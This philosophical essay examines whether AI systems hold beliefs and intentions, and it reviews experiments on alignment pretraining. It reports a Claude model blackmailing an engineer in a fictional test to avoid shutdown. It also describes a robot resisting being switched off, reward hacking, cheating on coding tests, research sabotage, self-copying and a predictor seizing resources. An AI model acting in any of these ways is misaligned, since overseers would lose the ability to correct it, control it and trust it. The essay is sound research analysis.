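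They contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which fits credences and utilities to a person's preferences. Someone could fit both even to an agent that acts at random, which needn't have learned anything. Their theorem avoids this by requiring the agent to succeed in the actual world.

### Could we log a system's attitudes?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to read beliefs, goals and similar attitudes directly from a system's workings. They would need to identify whole propositions rather than just active concepts, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" occur both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". They would also need to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

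Chalmers calls the ideal tool a thought logger, which would list a system's most important attitudes from moment to moment. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. If radical cognitivism were true of such a program, each entry marked "goal" would be a judgement about what the program was going to do.

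No existing tool can produce such a log. Researchers usually have to decide in advance which propositions to look for. In one experiment Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play Othello and used probes to find where it registered each piece. When they changed a black piece to a white one in the activations, the network made moves that suited the altered board. In another experiment, researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked about towers in Rome. Both edits changed something like a belief. Chalmers notes that researchers have not applied the Eiffel Tower method to goals.

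According to Chalmers, most theories of what a mental state is about appeal to the information it carries, to its use, or to both. A state carries information about cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present, and its use concerns cats if it makes a system talk about cats or look for them. The maze network's channels meet both conditions for the location of the cheese, so on these theories they are about that location. But whether they are a belief or a goal also depends on what happens when they don't match the maze.

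### What was the action for?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead defines intention by what would make an agent act differently. Roughly, an agent acts with the intention of causing an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also guaranteed the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

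The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans and stop people from switching it off. If someone guaranteed that it would stay on, it wouldn't need to stop them, so by this definition it intentionally resists being switched off.

Some actions have several purposes. If Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, keeping her money might be worse for her even if one of these outcomes were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make keeping the money just as good, and that includes only outcomes needed for this. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but that doesn't belong to any such set. A further refinement deals with chance. If a spy signals to a submarine to send it into a minefield, but the signal is lost and the submarine happens to go there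 anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause this.

The definition doesn't require the agent to expect success. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. The robot operates with the intention of saving the patient, although it should expect to fail. The definition therefore agrees with Bratman and conflicts with weak cognitivism. It also makes intention depend on the agent's beliefs about cause and effect and the utility it assigns to outcomes, which is close to the view that intentions consist of desires and beliefs about means. But it doesn't cover Ana's state of mind on Monday, when she is settled on going shopping and hasn't yet done anything about it.

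Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that relies only on behaviour, so that investigators can apply it to trained systems. The two versions agree only if the agent adapts as well as possible when circumstances change. If someone guaranteed that the maze network would get the cheese whatever it did, and it still went to the corner, this would suggest that it wasn't going there for the cheese. But the network may be unable to take account of the guarantee, since nothing in its training required it to.

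### Are these really beliefs and goals?

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" apply to machines at all. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against describing AI systems with these words. They reply that investigators can use familiar words precisely by giving them definitions that can be tested. Chalmers suggests using words with fewer associations, such as "models" and "goals", which don't imply that a system has a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

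The thermostat also passes the direction-of-fit test. Its reading changes to match the room's temperature, while its setting stays fixed and the heating changes the room's temperature to match it. The test can therefore distinguish two functions that states can have, but passing it doesn't show that a system has a mind. Someone who thinks that only minds have beliefs and desires will need a further criterion.

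Kiefer doubts that digital computers can have desires, but not that they can have beliefs. Kiefer argues that anything that leaves a trace can store information, so states like knowing and remembering are easy to build into a digital computer. Desires, however, have to produce movement from within, as a fire keeps itself going once lit. In a living thing, random physical activity helps to drive behaviour, and thinking is inseparable from the physical process. A digital computer has to suppress such activity to run its program reliably, so Kiefer concludes that nothing it simulates really wants anything.

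Kiefer offers reward hacking as a symptom. This happens when a system gets reward in a way its designers didn't intend, as when a cleaning robot that loses reward for seeing mess avoids looking at messy rooms. Kiefer expects any sufficiently capable system trained on rewards to do this. But that assumes the reward still governs what the system does, which isn't true of the maze network, since it never receives the reward and will go to an empty corner.

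The deeper claim is hard to test because it makes desire depend on what a system is made of, not only on what its states do. If a computer and an animal each had a state that persisted until the world matched it, and that led them to find ways to change the world, Kiefer would say that only the animal had a desire. Someone who defines mental states by their functional role would say that both did. If Kiefer is right, a chess program has no desire to win and plays using only what Kiefer calls cognitive states, which is how a radical cognitivist thinks people play too.

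## Would an AI whose goals are predictions come to share human values?

Kiefer doubts that a digital computer can want anything. Ratoff (2021) had already argued, in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, that a generally intelligent machine would come to want much of what decent people want. The value-alignment problem is how to ensure that future AI systems share our values. One policy is to build only systems that do, but bad actors are likely to ignore it. It would therefore be reassuring if any general AI acquired decent motives, whatever its builders wanted.

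### The argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any future AI with general intelligence will work by predictive processing. People may choose to build it that way, or it may be the easiest way, or the only possible one.
2. Such an AI does what its evidence leads it to expect agents to do.
3. Its evidence comes from human conduct, most of which is decent.
4. So it will come to value humanity as an end and avoid doing harm, whatever motives it began with.
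5. So it will pose little threat to humanity.

The paper's abstract states the first premise and both conclusions. The steps in between match Ratoff's account, in which Tom acquires his ends by generalising from what he has seen himself and others pursue.

Many AI researchers assume that intelligence and goals are independent, so that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. They call this the orthogonality thesis, and it fits the Humean view that beliefs alone don't motivate. But if desires are predictions based on evidence, a system that reasons well about people can't keep just any goal.

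### Safe but not much use

One reply is that a system that only predicted ordinary human conduct, and acted accordingly, would be fairly safe but not very useful. It might notice ways to seize power, but it would hardly ever use them, because people hardly ever do. But it would also behave like an ordinary person in its work, so it would add little to what people can already do. If a hospital asked it to cure a disease that nobody has cured, it should expect to fail, because its evidence is that people who attempt this fail.

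This reply is an objection to the premise that general AI will be built on prediction alone. Developers want systems that can do what people can't, and they already go beyond imitation. Once a language model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further, for example by rewarding it for solving math and coding problems.

Ratoff could answer that the AI takes only its ends from the human record. An AI that expects to help patients, because people do, could then work out the means and find a cure that nobody had thought of. This is a good answer to the charge that such an AI would be useless, but it weakens the case that it would be safe. People who want to cure a disease don't take over a country's power stations to run the calculations, partly because they couldn't. If the AI chooses its means by how well they work, the fact that people have usually chosen harmless ones no longer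 gives much assurance that the AI will too.

### Another target for the same machinery

The designers of a predictive-processing system can fix some of its predictions in advance and never let evidence correct them. The system will then try to make those predictions true. Prior preferences work this way, and with a few exceptions they can express any goal that a utility function can.

This objection is to the second step, that such an AI does what its evidence leads it to expect. An AI with a fixed preference for its owner's power could learn everything about human decency and use that knowledge to predict when people will trust its owner.

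Ratoff could reply that the argument isn't about systems with fixed preferences. But then the first premise has to be that nobody will build such systems, and the reasons given for the premise don't support that. If the brain is the model to copy, the sodium-deficient rats suggest that it has some fixed targets too. And Ratoff wanted an argument that would hold even if bad actors ignored everyone's advice.

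### Whose conduct is the evidence?

The premise about human decency is also open to doubt. Most people are kind to their neighbours most of the time, but people have also conquered and enslaved strangers, often ones much weaker than themselves. An AI more powerful than people might reasonably find those cases the most relevant.

The AI might also decide that people are the wrong comparison when it predicts its own behavior. Tom predicts what he will do partly from what people like him have done. An AI that knows it is an AI has reason to look at how AIs behave, and much of the writing on that subject is fiction in which machines turn on their makers. Ratoff could reply that fiction is not evidence of how real machines behave. A good reasoner would recognize this, but a system trained to predict text might not.

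Jan Kulveit describes a related danger in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. If minds act to make their predictions come true, someone who strongly predicts failure and suffering may do things that lead to them. Bratman's objection about tripping over the step assumed that people aren't drawn towards what they merely foresee. Kulveit thinks they sometimes are, though he presents his whole account as a best guess.

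A pessimist can bring about a failure without aiming at it. A student who is sure she will fail may stop revising because she sees no point, and still be delighted to pass, unlike Anscombe's student, who means to fail. An AI that gave up too soon would be a nuisance, but one that worked to make its pessimistic predictions true would be dangerous. Ratoff's second step seems to allow for the dangerous kind if the predictions are about what the AI itself will do.

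Even an AI that had no particular forecast to fulfil might cause trouble. Kiefer points out that a powerful predictor could in theory seize resources to ensure that it received only easily predicted inputs. It would do this because its training rewarded accurate prediction and it had found a way to predict more accurately, not because of anything in the human record. Ratoff's argument requires the AI to reduce its errors by behaving as people do rather than by simplifying the world, but the general idea of reducing errors doesn't favour either method.

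Language models only partly fit this description. Kulveit concludes in *Bridging Predictive Minds* that they resemble active inference agents except that they lack a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. The loop is tighter when a model runs a program, reads the output and tries again. Language models are first trained to predict mostly human text, so researchers can change that text and see whether the models behave differently.

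### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models that differed only in their training data about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

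The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers had drawn 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts and had based the invented documents on these. They took the rest from textbooks and wrote no documents about them.

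| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect extended to questions that no story had covered. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the stories only in the last tenth of training.

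All four models then had the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good stories still chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model that had read ordinary text. But the model that had read the bad stories now also did better than the ordinary one, when it should have done worse if models simply became what they had read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

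An earlier post on the project, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that harmless extra training undid some of the effect of the safety training, moving the models back towards their earlier rates of misalignment. This suggests that the first expectations a model acquires can outlast later training. However, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

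### Replications and failures

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effect shrank when OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 of the good documents, another on as many of the bad ones, and a third on neither, before training on mathematical and coding problems. On the original questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most of seven tests of conversation, good and bad documents had similar effects, and either kind left the model at least as well behaved as training on neither. On tasks in which the model could cheat or secretly break rules, the averages were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by drawing the model's attention to the subject.

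Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's model Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it had learned to expect AIs in stories to act. They trained it on documents about the principles Anthropic had written for it and on stories about AIs that follow them. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. They report that such improvements survived later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so their results don't strictly conflict.

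Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had trained on beforehand. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this effect is, using models that played a dispatcher choosing crews for trading voyages in an invented world. Some models had first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the charter and profit later favoured different crews, the first group followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose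 profit 92 per cent of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter models followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit models chose profit 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, however, the charter models still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar gap. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny hoped to prevent this by first training a model on 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating this way, maintained that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it scored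 between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misalignment, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 scored by cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

The documents did steer the model when the aim was to create a new association, between cheating and particular ethical views, rather than to break an old one. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers had used documents to break the old association. Jose and Stastny credit that success to an instruction in the prompt during training, which also worked in their own experiment.

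### Expectations, habits and reasons

The two-choice questions can't show that a model's expectations about itself move it to act, which is how Ratoff would like to interpret these effects. Tice and colleagues designed the questions to measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave, and a model can predict that without being moved to do anything. Similarly, a novelist who has read many spy stories can predict that a spy would lie to his wife without being moved to lie to her own husband.

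The blackmail test comes closer, because the model has to take steps towards an outcome. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, in a test where the model could sabotage research, Claude behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI some other name. We should expect this if the model acts on what it believes about the character it is playing, but also if safety training attached good habits to the name "Claude". Someone may likewise swear at home and never at work without having any view about which is really her.

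Blocking a model's usual way of doing something should help show whether it acts from habit or from a motive. Suppose a model has read that AIs in its position copy themselves to another computer, and it starts to do the same. If it has only learned a familiar sequence of steps, blocking the usual command should leave it stuck or lead it into another familiar sequence. If the expectation works as an intention, the model should look for another way to make the copy. Researchers could also give two models the same stories, telling one that the stories are about itself and the other that they are about a rival company's system. A larger effect on the first model's behavior would suggest that expectations about oneself matter beyond familiarity with the conduct.

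The charter experiment is evidence against the simplest version of Ratoff's view. If the model's belief about what it will do were also its motive, the extra examples should have changed what it said about itself as well as what it did. Ratoff could reply that the belief that guides the model's choices isn't the one it expresses in conversation. People can also sincerely say they will be patient with their children and then shout at them. But if we identify the guiding belief only by what the model does, calling it a belief adds nothing to a description of the model's behavior.

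Some of Anthropic's other results fit Gregory's view of desire better than Ratoff's. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, and its rate of misalignment on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas, worked just as well. If motives came from a record of what AIs do, the examples without reasons should have been enough. Ratoff might say that giving good advice is also conduct, and that the model could infer from it how such an adviser would act. Still, learning why something is worth doing seems to have changed the model more than learning that AIs do it.

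### What this means for safety

None of these experiments tests Ratoff's central claim, that a general AI would acquire decent motives regardless of its initial ones. To test it, researchers would have to start with a system that had a settled harmful goal, show it many examples of decent conduct without rewarding it for anything, and see whether the goal changed. On the Humean view, the system would get better at predicting decent people but keep its goal.

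Developers also don't need the philosophical thesis to use the measured effects. If stories about well-behaved AIs reduce blackmail, they are worth including whether they work by changing beliefs, desires or habits. The thesis would matter more if someone proposed to give a system true information about people and trust that it would come to share human values.

That would be risky even if Ratoff were right about how such a system works, because a goal that responds to evidence can also respond to bad evidence. The charter models had read 190 million tokens about the charter, and nearly all their later training examples were compatible with it. The 164 incompatible ones were the only later examples that showed what a dispatcher does when fairness costs money, so a system that predicts its own conduct from the record would be right to give them special weight. It therefore isn't enough for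 most human conduct to be decent, since most of it takes place when decency requires little sacrifice. Such an AI's predictions about itself would depend on how people behave when they could gain a great deal by harming someone and nobody could stop them.
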